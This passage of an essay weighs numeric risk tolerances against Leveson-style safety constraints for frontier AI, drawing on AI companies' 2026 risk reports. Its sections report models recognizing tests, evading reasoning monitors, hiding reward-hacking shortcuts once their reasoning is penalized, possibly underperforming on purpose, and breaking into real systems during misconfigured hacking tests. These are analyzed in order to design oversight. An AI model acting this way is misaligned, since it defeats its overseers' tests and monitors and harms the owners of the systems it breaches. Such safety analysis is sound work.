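per year, or two years of progress in one. Suppose now that progress without AI's help would have slowed to a factor of 3 per year, and that AI research tools keep it at 9. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the rate, compared with what would have happened without it. Under the clarified definition, the threshold is still not crossed, because the overall trend hasn't accelerated. Anthropic's reasoning is that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend isn't that. Still, a company could depend on AI for half its progress without triggering the strictest safeguards.

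Leveson's school holds that engineers should revise a constraint when they discover that an assumption behind it was wrong, and Anthropic had good grounds for some of its revisions. In 2024, for example, it dropped a requirement for stronger safeguards on models that could copy themselves to other computers, because it had concluded that the abilities it had specified weren't dangerous enough to need them. But these companies lack a higher controller that can distinguish justified revisions from excuses and reject the excuses.

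The board is a higher controller of sorts, as is the Trust at Anthropic, but both are part of the company. The law adds little so far, because the company still writes the constraints that a regulator would enforce. California can fine a large developer for violating its published framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.

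Anthropic itself thinks third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei's proposals for legislation include mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. If a legislature adopted them, they would supply most of the missing level. Without such laws, the delays of 2026 were choices that each company could have made differently.

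### The number behind "significantly"

Even an enforced threshold may depend on an unstated level of risk. Anthropic's first threshold concerns systems that can "significantly help" someone make a weapon, and its recommendation is that users should not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Careful people can disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold because they have different levels of risk in mind.

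In the earlier invented example of ten groups planning attacks, a threshold of 1 additional percentage point of success corresponds to one additional attack every 50 years without safeguards, while a threshold of 5 points corresponds to one every ten years. "Significantly" could mean either. The railway's rule avoids this ambiguity because it depends on whether a train is coming, which has a yes-or-no answer.

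A company can make a threshold more precise by tying it to a test score, but somebody still has to explain why a score of 60 percent is dangerous and 50 isn't. Researchers who favor numeric tolerances would use a risk model to do this. A follower of Leveson could instead set the score well below any level at which experts can describe a workable attack. This margin for error replaces the risk estimate, but it also means that the safeguards apply to models that may not need them.

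### Models that recognize tests

The feedback in this control structure comes mostly from tests, and some models can tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published with the model in November 2026, reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

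A simple calculation shows the effect on a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of real situations. It recognizes a fraction *q* of tests and then always behaves well. Testers will measure

r × (1 − q)

If *r* is 1 percent and *q* is 50 percent, the measured rate is 0.5 percent. If the next version misbehaves just as often in real use but recognizes 95 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.05 percent. The company would report a tenfold improvement that had not occurred. Running more tests would not help, because the error comes from the model recognizing tests, not from the sample size.

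The example assumes the worst about what the model does with its knowledge. A model may notice a test and behave as it would have anyway, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Knowing about a test also affects some tests more than others. A positive result on a capability test is reliable, because a model that solves a hard hacking task has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A negative result is less reliable, because a model might deliberately do badly. Capability thresholds depend on negative results, since a company leaves out safeguards when its tests find no dangerous ability.

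OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses what fixed tests can miss and describes other sources of feedback, including monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployments, and audits by people who try to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that its models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Extra sources of feedback help only if a model can't recognize all of them in the same way. In Leveson's terms, a controller with corrupted feedback has an inaccurate process model, and the constraint then fails without the controller noticing, as it did at Moerdijk, where the operators thought the restart was going slowly.

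A numeric risk estimate based on the same tests would be just as wrong, so the corrupted feedback is no reason to replace thresholds with tolerances. But it does count against a common argument for capability thresholds, that companies can measure capabilities more reliably than risk.

### Crude tolerances or real constraints

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes them as protocols for keeping risk "at an acceptable level". On this view, a capability threshold is a crude risk tolerance. The company has a level of risk in mind, works out roughly which capabilities would push risk above it, and publishes those capabilities because it can't defend a number. Supporters of numeric tolerances can fairly ask for the number, or at least for how the company got from it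 to the threshold.

Others value the policies as commitments that people can support without agreeing about the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 0.1 percent can both support a rule requiring strong filters on any model that can help make biological weapons. Engineers know from the rule what to build, and outsiders have something to check.

Two hypothetical cases show how these views differ. In the first, a model crosses a threshold, but the company's analysts calculate that even without safeguards it would cause a catastrophe only once in a billion years. The company may skip the safeguards if the threshold stands in for a tolerance, but must add them if it is a constraint. In the second, all the required safeguards are in place, but the analysts put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100 per year. The company could release the model if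 the threshold is a constraint, but not if it stands in for a tolerance.

Anthropic's early policy would mostly have worked as a constraint, because it listed safeguards for each level. The company now prefers to require a strong argument about risk, because it found a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid". In both imaginary cases, the current approach would give roughly the same answer as a tolerance, although it sets no number. OpenAI's framework combines the two. Reaching High capability triggers the duty to add safeguards regardless of the estimated risk, but the safeguards must reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

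An advocate of numeric tolerances would replace that word with a probability, while Leveson would replace it with a list of specific controls and the name of someone outside the company who can enforce them.

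## Monitoring safety assumptions instead of estimated risk

Every control works only if certain assumptions hold. A filter on dangerous requests assumes that all requests pass through it, and a test for misbehavior assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. In her 2015 paper on risk management, Leveson asks engineers to write such assumptions down and watch for leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption is broken or weakening. Engineers can then act on a warning sign without first estimating the change in risk.

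Companies in the process industries already track general indicators such as leaks and overdue maintenance. But Leveson wrote in 2026 that counting leaks would not have revealed the growing danger before the major process accidents of recent decades. She wants indicators specific to each plant or machine, based on what its safety depends on. The idea comes from the research organization RAND, which developed "assumption-based planning" mainly for the US Army. Defense planners can't know which allies or budgets the army will have in fifteen years, but they can list a plan's assumptions and prepare for those that could turn out wrong.

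### From assumptions to indicators

Leveson's main example is TCAS, a device that most airliners carry to prevent midair collisions. It reads signals from the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. Leveson helped certify it and wrote down the assumptions behind its design. Her method has roughly six steps:

1. **Find the hazards and their causes.** Analysts do this with STPA. One hazard is that TCAS contributes to two aircraft coming too close, and another is that it makes pilots lose control.
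2. **Write down the assumptions.** These are the things that must be true for the analysis and the controls to work. TCAS assumes that all aircraft have working transponders, because it can't detect one without.
3. **Judge whether each assumption could fail.** Leveson calls an assumption vulnerable if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. Analysts do not estimate how likely that is.
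4. **Protect the vulnerable ones.** A shaping action keeps an assumption true, such as an airspace rule that requires transponders. A hedging action prepares for its failure, such as regular audits of whether pilots follow the procedures.
5. **Set signposts.** A signpost is a foreseeable change with a planned response. The arrival of unmanned aircraft, which may maneuver in ways TCAS does not expect, could trigger a new safety analysis.
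6. **Check assumptions during operation.** Signposts only cover changes that somebody expected, so staff also look for changes that nobody planned.

Each leading indicator must include the assumption it concerns, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds. Leveson wants companies to write the response in advance, because people under pressure tend to explain bad news away. She also suggests giving the checks to somebody independent of the project's managers. The results must also reach the people who make the decisions. Years before the Challenger accident, tests had disproved the assumption that the booster's O-rings, its rubber seals, would back each other up independently, but nobody updated the database used for the launch decision.

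Traffic density is a simple case. The designers of TCAS wanted it to work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. A circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles covers about 78.5 square nautical miles, so it could contain

78.5 × 0.3 ≈ 24 aircraft

They assumed that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on this assumption. As an indicator, the assumption is that no such circle contains more than 24 aircraft. Air traffic authorities could count the aircraft in the busiest areas once a year, and engineers would recalculate the safety settings if the count came close to 24. The assumption was also due for review in 2010, whatever the count.

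Safeguards introduce their own assumptions. Pilots can turn off the instructions to climb or descend from TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, so that it does not distract them during takeoff. The designers assumed that pilots would do this only during takeoff or when landing on parallel runways. Airlines can and should check whether this assumption holds, because a pilot who forgets to turn the instructions back on loses the main protection TCAS offers.

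### The Überlingen collision

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, although both carried TCAS. The device and the controller on the ground had given one crew opposite instructions, and the crew followed the controller. The designers had foreseen such conflicts and decided that pilots should always follow TCAS, but this depended on several assumptions about other people:

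| Assumption | Before the collision |
|---|---|
| Two controllers are on duty | Had not held at night for some time |
| The airline trains its pilots to follow TCAS over the controller | Had not held for a long time, and apparently nobody was making sure of it |
| Pilots follow TCAS when the instructions conflict | Unknown, because nobody had checked |

Maintenance had also disabled the controller's audible collision warning that night, and he did not know it.

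Checking the night roster would have revealed the first problem, and calling the airline's training department might have revealed the second. Neither check required an estimate of how often aircraft collide. An estimate made when TCAS was certified would have stayed the same despite these changes unless somebody had updated its inputs.

### Approval times at NASA

After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA created an Independent Technical Authority, whose engineers had to approve any exception to the Shuttle's safety requirements. Leveson analyzed the new organization with STPA and found that it could fail without anyone making an unsafe decision. If reviews took too long, engineers would start to work around them.

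She therefore suggested tracking how long approvals took. If the times rose significantly, NASA would investigate why and redesign the process. This gives a warning while the reviews are still taking place.

Leveson does not specify how large an increase in review time is significant. A longer review could also mean that the reviewers have become more careful, so a company should find the reason before speeding anything up. An AI company could similarly track how long its safety staff take to approve a release. If it is racing a competitor, though, shorter reviews would probably be more worrying than longer ones.

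### The assumptions behind a "low" risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic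 could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more than the rating. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, it may stop being low with the next model, even if nothing else at the company changes. Leveson's method would treat that change as a signpost, because it is foreseeable.

Anthropic supports its rating with eight claims, which can be turned into a list of assumptions:

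| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Models can't do serious harm in secret | A new model is more capable, or an old one hid its ability in tests |
| Alignment tests would reveal severe misalignment | Models recognize the tests |
| Experience with earlier models applies to the current ones | The training changes, or behavior changes suddenly with scale |
| Monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model | Some agents run unmonitored, or a model evades the monitor |
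| Anthropic has considered the important threats | Harm comes about in a way that nobody listed |
| Nobody has deliberately trained a model to be misaligned | An insider or intruder tampers with the training |

All six are vulnerable by Leveson's test. Anthropic names stronger hidden capabilities, sudden changes with scale and undetected test awareness as limitations of its argument. METR (2026) had raised the problem of test awareness in March, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report.

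Two of these assumptions could become full indicators like this. The frequencies and limits are invented:

| | Harm in secret | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The model can't finish a long forbidden task without the monitors noticing | The monitors cover every agent that can reach sensitive systems |
| How to check | Testers tell the model to complete a harmless secret task during ordinary work, 60 times, and count how often the monitors miss it | A program compares the agents in the company's computing records with those on the monitor's list |
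| When | Before staff start using a new model, and after each major round of training | Every hour |
| Action | If the monitors miss even one, keep the model away from sensitive systems and redo the risk assessment | Stop any agent that is not on the list and examine what it did |

If the monitors catch all 60 attempts, the rule of three puts their miss rate below 5 percent for tasks of that kind. A model that wanted to hide its ability could fail on purpose, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one. The second check does not depend on the model's cooperation. It also addresses a kind of failure that has already occurred. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the failures that Anthropic disclosed in August, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents having access to sensitive resources.

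People can't respond to a signpost on time if they disagree about whether they have passed it. Anthropic's capability threshold for automated AI research is already a signpost, and it has this problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later.

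### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works through a problem before answering. This works only if training gives the model no reason to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does nothing else.

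Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. The run was small, and no production model came from it.

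Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them without mentioning it. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, the unmentioned ones increased to

1,260 × 0.364 ≈ 459

or about four times as many. Somebody who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. A risk estimate based on that search would have fallen while the problem got worse.

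An indicator for this assumption could be:

- **Assumption:** nothing in training rewards or penalizes the written reasoning.
- **How to check:** before the run, engineers give the grading program pairs of identical answers, one with reasoning that admits a shortcut and one without, and confirm that the scores match. During the run, they give the model tasks with a planted shortcut and measure how often it takes the shortcut without mentioning it.
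- **When:** before every run, after any change to the grading, and at regular intervals during training.
- **Action:** stop the run, go back to the last version that passed, and stop relying on the reasoning of any model trained after that.

If the grading program could see the reasoning, the paired answers would have exposed the mistake before training began. The planted shortcuts would have caught it later, but they are useful if the cause is something else. In a sample of 200 shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 22 to about 73, which is hard to overlook. Google later made a similar comparison. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before.

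Mowshowitz's list shows that Anthropic had also exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. This assumption has failed at two leading developers, so any company that monitors written reasoning should check it.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

The assumption that a test was cut off from the internet failed in the four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems. According to Anthropic, all four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A short script that tried to open an outside web page from inside the test would have revealed the connection before the model started.

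Anthropic instead found the incidents by searching old records. It used AI agents to find the tests that might have had internet access, but they missed some. In August, Anthropic came across the missing records and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then searched 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search also assumes that a model with internet access leaves such signs.

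The incidents also broke a second assumption, that a model would not break into real systems even if it could reach them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a list of complaints in which the critic Nathan Calvin noted that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked this back. Disconnecting the internet repairs only the first assumption, and a company that records only one cause for an incident may never check the other assumption.

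### Tracking an estimated risk level

Anthropic also tracks risk with ratings in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (SC Media, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating for models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing the recent security incidents. The rating thus changed only after models had attacked real systems, and staff can't tell from the new rating what to repair.

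An estimate has one advantage that separate indicators lack, which is that it adds things up. Suppose that a harmful action succeeds only if three independent safeguards all miss it, and that each misses 1 percent. The chance that all three miss it is 1 in a million. Now suppose that each gets worse and misses 3 percent, while the company's indicators call for action only above 5 percent:

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.000027

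The risk is 27 times higher, but no indicator has triggered. A company can reduce this problem by also acting when several indicators worsen together, but it needs at least a rough idea of the combined risk to decide how many is too many.

### Risk and control indicators

SaferAI's paired indicators resemble Leveson's. A Key Control Indicator is much like one of her checks on a safeguard, and in both cases the company decides its response in advance.

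But SaferAI's limits come from a risk model with assumptions that neither indicator tests. The fictional threshold of 60 percent on Cybench, for example, is valid only if the score still corresponds to the same skill in real attacks. In SaferAI's later modeling, Cybench appeared less informative than BountyBench, so this assumption was vulnerable. A developer could use the paired indicators to monitor known dangers and a Leveson-style check to test the link between the benchmark and real attacks, for example by comparing scores with incident reports every few months.

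### Safety cases that stay current

A developer can also keep revising a model's safety case after release. If each claim is linked to its evidence, the developer can trace a bad test result directly to the claims it undermines. Leveson's indicators suit this approach well because they determine when someone has to reopen the safety case.

Much of the documentation needed to monitor safety assumptions already exists. Anthropic's numbered claims are close to a safety case, and Google includes a section on key assumptions in its assessment of loss-of-control risk for Gemini 4 Argon. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. One reason to agree is that a company's staff may use a model for months before the public does. But periodic assessments also go out of date. Anthropic publishes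 one every three to six months, and a grading mistake like Google's could affect an entire training run between two assessments.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An outside auditor would struggle to falsify "the risk is low" but could test in an afternoon whether the monitor's list of agents includes every one that is running. The claim about the list is easier to test partly because it covers much less, so a company could pass every such check and still have a dangerous model.

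### Vulnerability and likelihood

Leveson partly concedes that deciding whether an assumption could plausibly fail requires a judgment of likelihood, though one that leaves less room for error. Her test implies a minimum probability, since an event that "could happen" in a system's lifetime presumably has a more than negligible chance. Engineers who disagree about whether an event is plausible therefore disagree about its likelihood.

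The ammonia study supports Leveson's point about error, because the seven teams gave very different estimates of how often some accidents would happen but would all have agreed that they could. Leveson also argues that asking whether an accident could happen encourages better thinking. People tend to judge an event unlikely when they can't imagine a cause, and her method makes them look for causes first.

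Her best defense is probably that mistakes do less harm under her method. Engineers who wrongly call an assumption vulnerable waste a little effort on an unneeded check, whereas a probability estimate that is too low can leave people unprotected if engineers use it to decide whether a hazard needs any protection. But wrongly calling an assumption invulnerable is just as dangerous, and the method's only safeguard against that is to recheck the judgment from time to time.

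### Which assumptions to check first

People can agree on these categories, but nearly every assumption falls into the same one. All six of Anthropic's assumptions are rated vulnerable, which doesn't help a company with limited staff decide where to start. Leveson ranks indicators by the severity of the hazard they relate to. This works for TCAS, where radio interference matters less than a collision, but it helps little with catastrophic AI risk, because most of the assumptions relate to the same catastrophe.

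Companies could instead start by checking the assumptions that support the most safeguards. If a model's written reasoning becomes misleading, this weakens monitoring, alignment tests and incident investigations, so checking that the reasoning is reliable should come before checking a filter that protects against one kind of request. When two assumptions support equally many safeguards, the company would have to judge which is more likely to fail, most obviously from its record of past failures. Likelihood would then affect only the order of the checks.

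### Too many indicators

Before the loss of Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Shuttle program. According to Leveson, none of them helped anyone predict the accident or see that the program was becoming more dangerous. She blames the lack of a method for choosing what to measure. But her own analysis of the Independent Technical Authority identified 250 risks for a single organization. She says shaping and hedging actions could deal with most of these without continual checks.

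False alarms make long lists of assumptions harder to use. If a company checks 250 assumptions a month and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it will average 2.5 false alarms a month, and the people who investigate them may stop taking alarms seriously. Bhopal's managers raised the threshold of an inconvenient temperature alarm, and an AI company that writes its own indicators could do the same.

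The list can also leave out the assumption that matters. If Shell's engineers had recorded the result of their 1977 catalyst test as an assumption, the switch to a new catalyst would have been an obvious signpost for repeating the test. But everyone treated the result as a fact about ethylbenzene. Analysts using STPA will find such an assumption only if somebody asks what the designers took for granted.

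### Evidence that the method works

Leveson's evidence is mostly about whether engineers can apply the method. Documenting the TCAS assumptions did not take her unreasonable effort, though she says this is "clearly not scientific proof". Ioannis Dokas and colleagues tried a related method, EWaSAP, at a drinking water treatment plant. They identified 43 warning signs, and the staff already used six of them. The plant's managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. This is decent evidence that the method finds signs experienced people have missed, but nobody has shown that the 14 additions prevented an accident.

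The accident cases are open to hindsight bias. Leveson writes that there are always warning signs before a major accident, and at Überlingen there clearly were. But other control centers may have had one controller on duty at night for years without a collision. To find out how well a broken assumption predicts an accident, researchers would have to check the same assumptions at many sites and count the accidents and near misses at each.

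Major accidents are so rare in aviation and the chemical industry that it could take decades to learn whether monitoring safety assumptions prevents them. AI developers could learn faster, because they run many training runs and tests, and small failures are common. A group of companies could agree to check whether their graders can see the model's written reasoning and whether their test environments are really offline, record how often each check fails, and compare how many incidents follow with and without the checks.

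## One release decision under a numeric tolerance and under constraints

Suppose an AI company wants to release a model called Heron in two countries. Heron can give some help with making biological weapons and with attacking power grids. One country's regulator enforces a numeric risk tolerance, and the other's enforces safety constraints. The company, the model and all the numbers are invented.

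### Heron under a numeric tolerance

The tolerance is 1 in 10,000 per year for attacks that kill more than a thousand people, and it covers biological attacks and grid attacks together. The company has to estimate the risk. For biological attacks it uses the figure from the earlier example, in which a model without safeguards would cause 0.02 additional attacks a year. Its filters fail for 0.4 percent of the groups that ask for help. Fewer groups plan deadly attacks on power grids, so the figure without safeguards is only 0.002 a year. But the filters fail for 3 percent of these groups, because an attacker's requests look much like those of someone defending a network:

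0.02 × 0.004 + 0.002 × 0.03 = 0.00008 + 0.00006 = 0.00014

Either danger alone would be within the tolerance, but the total is 40 percent above it, so the regulator refuses permission. The company could meet the limit exactly by halving the biological filters' failure rate or by cutting the hacking filters' rate to 1 percent. It improves the biological filters, because stricter hacking filters would also block defenders. The estimate falls to 0.0001 and the regulator approves the release.

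A reviewer can check the arithmetic and can measure the filters' failure rates by hiring people to attack them. The other three inputs are the same guesses as in the earlier example. If each could be wrong by a factor of three, the true risk could be from 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 370 per year.

### Heron under constraints

The other regulator asks for a hazard analysis, a list of constraints and evidence that something enforces each one. The company applies STPA to its release process, as in the earlier analysis of a release decision, and its list includes these four constraints:

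| Constraint | What enforces it | How a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public must not get substantial help with a biological weapon | Filters on requests and answers | Have skilled attackers try to get past the filters for 200 hours |
| Only vetted security staff may get working attack code | Identity checks on accounts | Apply for access under a false name |
| The tests must cover the version that the company releases | A release manager outside the product team | Compare the version numbers |
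| The company must be able to shut off every copy, including those on partners' sites | Staff on call day and night | Order a drill and time it |

The reviewer compares the version numbers and finds that the testers examined Heron before its last three weeks of training. The regulator stops the release until the company repeats the tests, even if everyone thinks the risk is low. A careful reviewer in the other country might have noticed the same problem, since outdated tests also make the estimate less reliable. But the company there met its legal duty once its estimate was within the limit.

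### New evidence after the release

The two regulators would react very differently to some kinds of news:

| Event | Numeric tolerance | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services count thirty groups planning biological attacks instead of ten | The estimate rises to 0.00018 per year, so the company must improve its safeguards or withdraw Heron | Nothing changes, because no constraint mentions the number of groups |
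| Somebody publishes a wording that gets half of these groups past the biological filters | The estimate rises to about 0.01 per year, a hundred times the tolerance | The company is violating a constraint and must repair the filters or withdraw Heron |
| A partner offers Heron on its own site without filters | The company must guess how many groups will find the site before it can update the estimate | The company must cut off the partner at once |

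The extra groups are the strongest argument for the tolerance, because the danger from biological attacks has tripled and the regulator enforcing constraints has no reason to act. The company could have recorded the number of groups as an assumption and monitored it, as Leveson recommends, but somebody would still have to decide how many groups are too many. The partner's site is the strongest argument for constraints, because nobody needs to forecast whether terrorists will visit it to know that it should have the filters.

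### Who decides how safe is safe enough

The regulator with the tolerance had to choose a limit, 1 in 10,000, and publish it, so anyone who thinks it too loose can object. The choice involves hard questions, such as how much to value future generations and how cautious to be when little is known. Koessler and colleagues see this as a reason to start the discussion early, because companies already answer these questions implicitly each time they release a model. A numeric limit can also reflect a view about fairness. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

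The regulator enforcing constraints never stated an acceptable risk, but it made a similar choice when it set the test at 200 hours of attacks, since filters that survive 200 hours might fail after 2,000. The people who would bear the remaining risk are unlikely to find that choice in a testing manual or object to it.

Supporters of constraints can answer that a published limit misleads the public if nobody can tell whether a company meets it. People also don't have to agree on an acceptable risk to agree that a partner's site needs filters. These are good reasons to have constraints, but someone still has to decide how strong the filters must be. On this question the tolerance seems to me clearly better, because it lets the people affected by the decision see it.

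### Dividing effort between biology and hacking

After improving its biological filters, the company estimated 0.00004 attacks a year with biological weapons and 0.00006 on power grids. If the same money could halve either figure, the company should spend it on the hacking filters. Constraints don't show where to spend the money, because the company has to satisfy all of them. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company can make this comparison by estimating its risks, without setting a limit on the total.

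But the advice depends on the guesses being accurate. If the estimate for grid attacks were twice the true figure and the one for biological attacks were right, the company should have spent the money on biology. The company also measures the two dangers differently, so a common unit makes the results look more comparable than they are. It may, for instance, have tested how much Heron helps volunteers with laboratory tasks but taken its hacking figure from a benchmark.

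Money also tends to go to the hazards that have a number. The company's sum leaves out the possibilities that Heron damages other people's systems on its own initiative or that an employee tampers with its training. Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo similarly argue in their thesis *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021) that engineers who use risk matrices overlook any hazard they cannot quantify. Their alternative ranks STPA findings by how effective the measures against each hazard are, and they tried it on a planned military helicopter program. Applied to Heron, it would direct attention to the hazards with the weakest controls, including an employee's tampering. It could also direct a lot of money to a weakly controlled hazard that is very unlikely.

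### Low estimates and paper compliance

The company could have met the tolerance from the start by guessing that six groups a year, not ten, attempt a biological attack, and by lowering its guess for attacks on power grids in the same proportion. Its first estimate would then have been 0.000084, and nobody could have proved these guesses wrong. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

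They suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require companies to involve outside assessors. A company could also divide the question among separate assessors. One would estimate how much the model helps a group come up with a biological weapon, and others would consider acquiring the material, multiplying it, preparing it and releasing it. No assessor would then know what the final number will be. But this only prevents deliberate adjustment of the total. If all five assessors know that their client would like low numbers and each reduces an estimate by a quarter, the result is

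0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.24

or less than a quarter of what it should be.

Companies can game constraints by producing documents. According to Leveson, the inspectors at Moerdijk mostly checked paperwork and excused behavior that they could have treated as violations. She also cites the Nimrod aircraft that Britain's Royal Air Force lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The accident inquiry concluded that the safety work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe rather than on looking for features that might be unsafe. Heron's company could satisfy a constraint on paper by appointing a release manager who has the formal power to stop a launch but would lose a bonus by using it. If the company writes its own list of constraints, it can also leave out the partners' sites.

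A regulator can reduce this problem by testing the controls instead of reading about them. It can order the shutdown drill without warning, or apply for access under a false name. Touzet and colleagues report that Leveson wants engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe, because people who set out to prove it safe tend to ignore contrary evidence. A regulator with enough staff can therefore detect paper compliance more easily than an estimate that is too low, since inspectors cannot establish how many terrorist groups will ask Heron for help next year.

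### What a regulator or court can enforce

To enforce a numeric limit, the regulator has to show that a company exceeded it. In court, the company's expert might say 0.00003 per year and the regulator's expert 0.001, and a judge would have no good way to choose. Koessler and colleagues expect that checking compliance would take a lot of effort and expertise, and that regulators might have to make their own estimates. An attack in the first year would count heavily against the company, which had estimated the chance of this at only 1 in 10,000, but enforcement is much less useful once a thousand people have died.

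Breaking a constraint is a more ordinary offense. An inspector can testify that a partner's site had no filters on a certain day. The Dutch court that fined Shell for taking insufficient measures at Moerdijk likewise judged what the company had done. American nuclear licenses depend on compliance with rules for a similar reason.

Vague legal duties are hard to enforce under either approach. Koessler and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires the remaining risk from high-risk AI systems to be "judged to be acceptable". A court would need either a number or a list of expected measures to apply that standard.

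The best argument for the tolerance is that constraints become outdated. A regulator that required particular filters in 2024 might have left out measures needed for models that carry out long tasks on their own. Under a tolerance, a company has to address the new danger in whatever way works, and it has a reason to look for cheaper and better safeguards. A company that satisfies every constraint on an outdated list can cause a disaster without breaking the law. Regulators could update the list, but they rarely write rules as quickly as companies release new models, which is every few months.

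### Hazards that nobody has listed

Both regulators depend on the company's analysts to identify the dangers. If the analysts overlook a scenario, the risk estimate omits it and nobody writes a constraint against it. Most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The case for constraints is therefore stronger if STPA finds hazards that other methods miss.

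The best evidence that STPA can find flaws other methods miss is a 2022 fertilizer plant study by Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas. A HAZOP team led by people with decades of experience recommended 436 actions, and independent reviewers looked for gaps in its results. The team still missed a flaw behind a later hydrogen fire, which an STPA team found. The flaw was in a unit that removes carbon dioxide from gas. The plant lacked a requirement for a valve to cut off the supply of seal gas, which keeps other gas from leaking out of machinery, when a reactor called the methanator shut down.

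HAZOP may have missed the flaw because it looks for departures from the design, and a valve that stays open is not a departure if the design never calls for it to close. Both teams found ordinary problems such as a blocked valve, but the HAZOP team did not adequately consider unsafe logic in the automatic controls, conflicting commands from different controllers, or common causes that could defeat several protections at once.

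The study has several weaknesses:

- The fire had already exposed a flaw that the HAZOP team had missed. On that flaw, STPA could do better than HAZOP or equally badly, but it could not do worse. A fairer test would also include flaws that HAZOP had caught and that STPA might miss.
- Leveson gives the number of HAZOP actions but not the number of STPA recommendations. A team that makes 2,000 recommendations has a better chance of including the right one, and the plant would have more trouble following them all.
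- The STPA team could ask specific questions about the system. The answers contained only information from before the plant opened, but anyone who knew about the fire might still have given something away by the way they answered.
- Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, so he wasn't a neutral judge of the method.

Leveson finds other published comparisons even weaker, because they often compare expert HAZOP users with STPA beginners and use very simple systems. Such comparisons would tend to underrate STPA.

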